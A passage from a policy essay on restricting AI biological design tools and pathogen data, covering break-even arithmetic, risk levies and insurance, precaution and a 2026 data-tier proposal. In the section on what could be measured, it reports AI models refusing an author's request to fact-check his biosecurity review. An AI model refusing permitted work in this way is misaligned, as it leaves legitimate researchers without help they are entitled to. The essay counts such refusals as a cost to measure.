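Greene and Casagrande (2022), in *A Simple Benefit Assessment Framework to Support Decisions on Human Pathogen Research*, find that reviewers of pathogen research almost always rely on specialists' opinions and rarely estimate benefits in lives or QALYs. Outsiders can't easily check these opinions, and specialists who disagree have no obvious way to settle their disagreements. Economists can more easily estimate the average return on all of science, as Clancy did, because the unpredictable results of individual projects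 partly cancel out, but that average reveals little about a particular tool.

### What is missing on the risk side

The rule of thumb about events that haven't happened is even less helpful for attacks than for accidents. If a kind of attack has not occurred in 50 years, its yearly chance could be anything up to 6%. RAND's 1% fits that record, and so does a figure a thousand times smaller. Accident researchers can improve on this by counting spills and near misses, but attack planning leaves fewer traces, and governments keep much of what they know about it secret. Gryphon's team used open sources to sort past incidents by the type of attacker and what they did, but many of the combinations it considered were hypothetical or had a single historical case.

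Attackers also respond to what defenders do, unlike causes of accidents such as a broken seal or a tired technician. Nobody may have misused a tool because it is useless to attackers, or because they had an easier method that a new rule has just closed. Past behaviour is therefore a poor guide to behaviour after a restriction, which e is supposed to measure. Insurers do sell cover against terrorism, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, so rough prices are possible. But insurers can limit what they pay out and raise premiums the following year.

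Casagrande calculated that if someone covertly infected a member of the public once every 50 to 200 years, for instance with a stolen sample, such acts would be as dangerous as accidents. He judged from past thefts and similar incidents that security deserved as much attention as safety. That judgement doesn't require an exact rate of covert infections, though it does depend on his estimate of the accident risk.

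AI developers and outside testers have run many tests of whether a model can answer questions about virology or plan an experiment, but these tests don't measure p. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of hundreds of papers that is largely about the gap between such scores and an estimate of real-world risk. To get from a score to p, an analyst needs to know how many people would try, how many of them would use the model, how much it would improve their chance of success, and how far the resulting outbreak would spread. A test score bears only on how much the model would improve their chance of success, and the novice trial showed how weak even that link can be.

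### Estimates that nobody wants to publish

Better data would not be enough if the people who hold them prefer not to do the calculation, and both sides are safer using words than numbers. If a company announced a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance that its model would contribute to a mass killing, lawyers and legislators would quote the figure after any incident, and journalists would ask why the company had released the model. A security organisation that estimated a very small e for a proposed rule would be arguing against its own proposal.

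People who publish numbers usually publish ones that support what they already wanted. Lipsitch and Inglesby published their estimates while defending a pause in funding, and Fouchier disclosed that he worked in the field, received American and European grants for it and held a related patent. Lipsitch and Inglesby said that risk assessors should have no personal stake, and Selgelid reports a perception that scientists with possible conflicts of interest had dominated the debate. Incentives also reduce the raw data available. Farquhar and colleagues warn that laboratories will report fewer accidents and near misses if a report costs them money.

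Most claims that reach the public are unquantified. The protein designers who signed the 2024 statement said that the benefits of their tools far outweigh the potential harm, but they estimated neither. Although they may be right about most tools, the statement covers the whole field, and the potential harm from the few riskiest models could still outweigh their benefits.

In 2026 some supporters of restriction also claimed, without rigorous numbers, that narrow limits on the most sensitive pathogen data would not substantially hamper science. The claim is plausible, since most biologists never use such data. To check it, somebody would have to count the groups that train models on those data and measure how much worse their models become without them. The losses would fall mainly on virologists, who might consider them substantial.

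AI developers' own rules also leave out the probability. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set its "High" level for biology at a model that gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat. The framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but set no limit on its yearly probability. Anthropic's rules at the time used a similar threshold, whether a model could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background. These thresholds are practical because a company can test a model's abilities but not the probability of an attack. Aircraft engineers can work to a limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours because they have failure rates for the parts. Without such rates, a biosecurity team would have to make up the probability of an attack.

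### What could be measured now

Several terms in the inequality can be estimated without forecasting an attack. Companies that run models on their own servers can already count the requests they refuse, and they could publish the totals by field, along with the share that independent biologists judge harmless. Such a count would include cases like Turner's. He set a group of Claude agents to check the facts and figures in his biosecurity review, but he met refusals from nearly every model he tried, so he did the checking by hand. He lost some time but finished the paper. A survey of refused users would show how many rephrased the question, went elsewhere or gave up. The first two groups contribute to D and the last to L.

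Managed-access programmes could record the date of each application and decision, and publish the wait for each type of applicant, including those who withdrew. The slowest cases matter more than the average, and a single figure can hide them. A programme that approves professors in two days and new companies in four months could still report a short median wait.

Switching is also measurable, at least for researchers. A programme could contact rejected applicants after three months and ask what they were using instead. About 100 answers would give the switching rate to within roughly eight percentage points, which is enough to tell 80% from 95%. People who abandoned their projects would probably be less likely to reply, so the true rate might be lower than the survey result. When there are more qualified applicants than staff can vet at once, a lottery for places in the queue would give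 better evidence. It would create the missing comparison group, because applicants admitted early and late would differ only by chance.

Researchers could gather some of the evidence about risk too, even though they can't survey attackers. Casagrande called for direct research on how often people in laboratories make mistakes, and argued that it deserves at least as much money as similar research in the nuclear, chemical and transport industries. A laboratory trial could also measure how much a design tool helps trained biologists, using a harmless protein as the target. It would have to be larger than the 2025 trial of novices, which was too small to reliably detect even a doubling of the odds of success.

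## Ways to decide without agreed numbers

Most of those measurements would take years, but developers and governments are deciding on tools now. Some decision methods need only a threshold or an estimate of one side of the inequality. Others limit the damage from a wrong decision.

### How effective a restriction has to be

Clancy and RAND used break-even analysis mainly to solve for the probability of a catastrophe. For a single tool, the most uncertain term is often e, the share of the risk that the restriction removes, so the example below calculates how large e must be to break even. The example's numbers are illustrative, except for the two figures on medical progress, which come from Clancy.

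The world's yearly death rate fell from about 10 per 1,000 people in 1985 to 7.5 in 2019, an average fall that Clancy rounds to 0.000075 per person each year. He credits science with 56% of that decline. In a population of 8.05 billion, each year of scientific progress therefore prevents about 340,000 more deaths a year.

Suppose that restricting a design tool slows this progress by 0.1% for one year. That could happen if one medical project in a hundred needed the tool and each of those lost a tenth of a year's progress. About 340 more people would then die each year, and if research took ten years to make up the lost ground, the total would be 3,400 lives. Suppose also that a human-caused pandemic has a 1% chance of happening in the year of the restriction and would kill 20 million people. The expected loss is 200,000 lives, so the break-even value is

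e* = 3,400 / 200,000 = 1.7%

If the yearly chance is 0.06%, the expected loss falls to 12,000 lives and the restriction has to remove 28% of the risk to break even. The table gives the break-even share for other combinations.

| Slowdown for one year | Lives lost over ten years | Break-even at a 1% chance | At 0.3% | At 0.06% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 340 | 0.17% | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| 0.1% | 3,400 | 1.7% | 5.7% | 28% |
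| 1% | 34,000 | 17% | 57% | More than all the risk |

RAND's figures imply that compulsory screening of DNA orders would remove about 1.5% of the EU's expected loss from human-caused pandemics. A restriction that has to remove 1.7% of the world's risk must do slightly better. This is a lot to expect from restricting one tool with good substitutes, but it may be possible for a restriction that covers the few most dangerous tools.

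The 28% break-even share is probably too high. The 0.06% is the superforecasters' yearly rate for 2030 to 2050 of pandemics that kill at least 80 million people, four times the 20 million in the example. With 80 million deaths, the break-even share falls to 7%. An analyst should take the probability and the death toll from the same forecast, as the dispute over RAND's 1% also showed.

The ten-year setback is an assumption too. Clancy's model instead assumes a permanent setback that begins after a 74-year lag. With his 2% discount rate, the loss is about 3,800 lives, which is close to the 3,400 in the example, though partly by chance. Without discounting, the number of lives lost to a permanent setback would be unlimited.

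People who disagree about p can sometimes reach the same decision this way. Someone who thinks a restriction would remove a third of the risk should support it at every probability in the middle row, and someone who thinks it would remove 1% should oppose it at every one. If the restriction would remove 10%, the answer depends on p, and the method only identifies what the parties need to argue about. An advocate can make the threshold look easy to meet by choosing a large death toll or a small slowdown, so a table with several values is harder to misuse than a single break-even figure.

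### Charging for the risk

Break-even analysis still requires an estimate of the lost research. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this in a 2017 proposal written with gain-of-function experiments in mind. An expert body or an insurer would estimate only a project's risk and convert the expected harm into a sum of money, which the funder would add to the project's cost. Grant reviewers already weigh uncertain scientific promise against cost, so they could judge the project as usual, with the expected harm to society included in its cost.

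A public body could set the price and collect it as a levy. Alternatively, the law could make laboratories liable for accidents even when nobody was negligent, and require them to insure. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of foot-and-mouth disease, which escaped from a site at Pirbright in England in 2007 because of badly maintained drains. Prosecutors could not show that any particular party had been negligent, so the government, farmers and shoppers bore the cost. An insurer that had to pay for such accidents would want to estimate the risk accurately, and could charge careful laboratories less.

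Even a small risk would mean a very large levy on a free design tool. Suppose that publishing a model adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 20 million people. That is 200 expected deaths a year, or $2 billion at $10 million a life. If the added chance is 1 in 10 million, the levy is $20 million. Few university groups could afford either amount, and they earn nothing from downloads, so a levy would usually work as a ban unless a funder paid it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest raising research budgets to compensate, since the public already bears the cost of the risk without seeing it.

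Those two prices differ a hundredfold because of the same disagreement about probability. Charging for risk removes the need to estimate benefits, but it makes the risk estimate matter even more.

Another problem with insurance is that no insurer could pay for a global pandemic. Most laboratories couldn't either, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them no reason to worry about damage beyond the value of their assets. Farquhar and colleagues cite American nuclear law as a precedent. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators of private nuclear plants liable for accidents and required them to buy as much insurance as the market would sell. Under its latest version, the operators must together cover more than $10 billion of further costs. But the act also caps their liability, so they don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents, which can encourage them to take too much risk.

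For AI, the cap would currently be very low. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. If an insurer covered only the first $50 million of a catastrophe with a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance, it would expect to pay out $500 a year, while the expected harm would be $2 billion a year. A premium based on that $500 would give a developer almost no reason to be careful.

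Larger policies are not for sale. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the newspaper that cover in the billions "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic warned in its stock-market listing papers that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers have also been excluding AI from ordinary policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed in 49 American states by mid-2026. These reports concern AI companies in general. The market for insuring university design tools would be much smaller, and insurers would have less reason to study the risk.

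Insurance also suits accidents better than attacks. If a terrorist used a published model, the victims would have to prove in court that the model had contributed to the attack, and Farquhar and colleagues expect long disputes. They also fear that unclear liability would deter researchers from useful work. A levy avoids these problems because the developer pays before any harm occurs. However, developers and security organisations would both lobby the body that sets it, and a levy in one country could drive some work abroad.

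A levy could be useful even if its overall level were wrong, as long as the differences between charges were roughly right. A developer who keeps a model on a server and checks users could pay much less than one who publishes the weights. Gryphon's analysts also found relative risks easier to estimate than absolute ones. Farquhar and colleagues suggest setting one price for each broad category of work, which would reduce paperwork.

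### Guarding against the worst case

Some people would act before anyone has a usable probability. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, quoted by Newsmax, argues that experts are bad at predicting what AI will be able to do, and that it is worth trying to prevent the worst case "even if we're unsure exactly when it might happen".

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the strongest form of the precautionary principle, which would forbid an activity until somebody proves it safe. Restricting a useful technology also creates risks, so the principle would forbid both releasing a design tool and holding it back. But he sees a case for a narrower rule when an outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability. Under this rule, which decision theorists call maximin, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, though they should still consider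 the downsides of the precaution.

For most design tools, maximin surprisingly favours open release over restriction. Suppose the worst result of an open release is an engineered pandemic that kills a billion people. Maximin would favour a restriction that made this impossible if the worst remaining event were a natural pandemic that killed 100 million. But if an attacker could still cause the engineered pandemic with another tool, and the restriction slowed vaccine research enough to raise the toll to 1.05 billion, the restriction would have the worse worst case. Maximin would then favour the open release, even if the restriction made the attack a hundred times less likely.

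A rule that ignores probabilities is a poor guide to restrictions, because few restrictions remove a danger completely. It is also unclear whether the probabilities are unknown in the sense that Sunstein's rule requires. Forecasters' estimates differ widely, but hardly anybody thinks a catastrophe next year is as likely as not.

The main objection to precaution is that delay can be catastrophic too. Using the figures in the break-even example, if all science stopped for a year and took ten years to catch up, 3.4 million people would die. That is about a sixth as many as in the pandemic that kills 20 million, but these deaths would be close to certain, whereas the pandemic has a 1% chance. Anyone who wants to avoid catastrophes should therefore oppose a very broad restriction. The objection is much weaker against a restriction that slows progress by 0.1%, except during a pandemic.

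Economic models differ in a similar way. Clancy describes a 2016 model by Charles Jones in which people give up some economic growth for safety as they become richer, because extra income matters less to them than staying alive. In a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a larger economy is more dangerous in any given year, but faster growth can lower the total risk by making society rich enough to spend heavily on safety sooner. Both models describe whole economies, so they apply only loosely to a single tool, but Aschenbrenner's shows how slowing progress could prolong a dangerous period.

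A more practical form of precaution is to spend a limited amount on making the worst cases less likely, much as a household buys fire insurance without knowing the chance of a fire. The limit keeps a mistaken precaution from doing great harm and favours restrictions that affect few researchers.

### The 2026 proposal on pathogen data

The best-developed narrow restriction of this kind is a plan in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) to control a small part of the data that developers train models on. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with several of the same authors, sets out the details and sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels.

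| Level | Data, in outline | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | Data on traits that help viruses cause pandemics in animals | Users prove their identity |
| 3 | Data on traits such as spread and immune evasion in viruses likely to infect people | Approval of each use |
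| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance and the strictest monitoring |

The rules would apply only to newly created data, so researchers could continue using everything already published. This keeps the loss to science small but limits how much risk the plan can remove, because an attacker could use the older data too.

The plan assumes that models learn dangerous abilities from particular data, and some evidence supports this. ESM3 and Evo 2 did worse on viral tasks when their developers left out viral data. In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (October 2026), the British government's AI Security Institute found that leaving data out was effective and selective, but that further training could undo it. Bloomfield and colleagues want to control the data itself, which would make such training harder. They concede that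 some models predict how well a virus will do from genetic sequences alone. If models can learn enough from such plentiful data, the levels would need revision.

Under the plan, legitimate researchers could still use the restricted data. At the two highest levels they would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where approved users run programs on the data and can remove only results that have passed a check. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records in England and the United States. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown these systems work for training large AI models, which needs far more computing power. They want the US Congress to pay for a shared system so that small laboratories can comply, and the *Science* paper recommends that governments not exclude scientists from poorer institutions and countries.

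The review process is meant to avoid the delays of earlier rules. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write clear rules for classifying data. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting them, and a local or regional committee would check the decision by a guaranteed deadline. The Board would review the most worrying experiments itself. Researchers could appeal to an independent body. Under the National Institutes of Health's rules for human genetic data, appeals are difficult or impossible, and committees can take months to review a request. The Board's rules would also cover private companies, unlike many American rules that bind only scientists with government grants.

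Bloomfield and colleagues insist on precise definitions, and the reaction to new American rules on risky pathogen research supports their view. Marc Lipsitch, who wants stricter controls on such research, said that officials could apply the rules in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thought the rules were meant to discourage all kinds of research on infectious disease. A vague rule can do much more harm than its text suggests, because scientists who can't tell whether it applies may avoid the subject altogether.

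### Objections to the data plan

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who supports the plan, offers some of the most useful criticism of it. The paper points out that much of the early research on the new coronavirus might have fallen into level 3 or 4. Scientists published the virus's genome on 10 January 2020, and companies were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The plan allows governments to lift restrictions during an outbreak, but a panel would have had to do so while nobody knew how serious the outbreak was.

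The speed of exceptions could decide whether the plan is worthwhile. Suppose, for illustration, that slow exceptions delayed a pandemic vaccine by one week. By the two estimates for COVID-19 vaccination given earlier, the delay would cause about 280,000 deaths or about 12,500. If the chance of such a pandemic is 3% a year, the expected loss is between 400 and 8,400 lives a year. The loss from the 0.1% slowdown in the break-even example was 3,400 lives, so a badly designed exception could do more damage than the restriction does in all ordinary years. One remedy would be to open the data automatically when health authorities report that a new virus is spreading between people, and let the Board close them again if it has strong reasons.

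The same academic raises a different problem with managed access to tools in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026). University promotion committees reward scientists for publishing open software and models, and most would give little credit for a controlled release. Hosting a model for approved users also costs money for years after the grant ends. Rules may therefore fail in the university laboratories that build most of the documented models unless funders pay for hosting and universities change what they reward.

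Critics also question how long a narrow rule would stay narrow. Jaime Yassif of NTI, who favours tiers, says it is an open question whether controls on human pathogen data would be enough or would have to cover broader sets of biological data. The *Science* paper argues that scientists already accept limits on access to private health data, but those limits are also disputed. When the National Institutes of Health proposed wider controls on data from human volunteers, including a bar on requests from China, Russia and four other countries, researchers running a large study of adolescent brains called the policy overly broad, The Transmitter reported. A similar bar by country on pathogen data would exclude many legitimate virologists.

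Supporters expect the plan to restrict little research. The break-even table shows how much risk the plan would need to remove to justify a given slowdown in medical progress. At a 1% yearly chance of a pandemic, a 0.01% slowdown would require removing only 0.17% of the risk. If officials widened the plan until the slowdown reached 1%, it would need to remove 17%, which is unlikely for a rule that leaves all existing data open.

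### Restrictions with an end date

Time limits guard against restrictions that outlast their usefulness. *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that preventing misuse requires rules for the embargo period, before a model becomes widely available. Evaluators would test the model during that period and should account for what it could learn from additional data. A temporary embargo fits the evidence on substitutes, since other teams matched AlphaFold 3 on most tasks within about six months.

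Suppose a restriction removes 5% of the risk in its first year, and this share halves every year as attackers find other tools. In the main break-even example, where the threshold is 1.7%, the restriction passes in the first two years and fails in the third, when it removes only 1.25%. Researchers will be finding other tools too, so the threshold also falls, but the cost of checking users remains. An annual review would show when the restriction stops being worthwhile.

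An expiry date also changes what happens when nobody acts. Legislators who would rather allow harm than cause it may leave an old restriction in place, because repealing it would make them responsible for any attack that followed. If the restriction expires automatically, its supporters have to show that it still works.

Automatic expiry suits a restriction on a tool that others have already matched, because lifting it would add little danger. It suits the most sensitive pathogen data poorly, because if the rule lapsed through neglect, scientists could publish the data and nobody could recall them. In the companion paper, Bloomfield and colleagues ask the Board to revisit its rules regularly but set no expiry date. For levels 3 and 4, a compulsory review with a published decision would be safer than automatic release, provided that the Board had to estimate each time how much research the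 rule had delayed.
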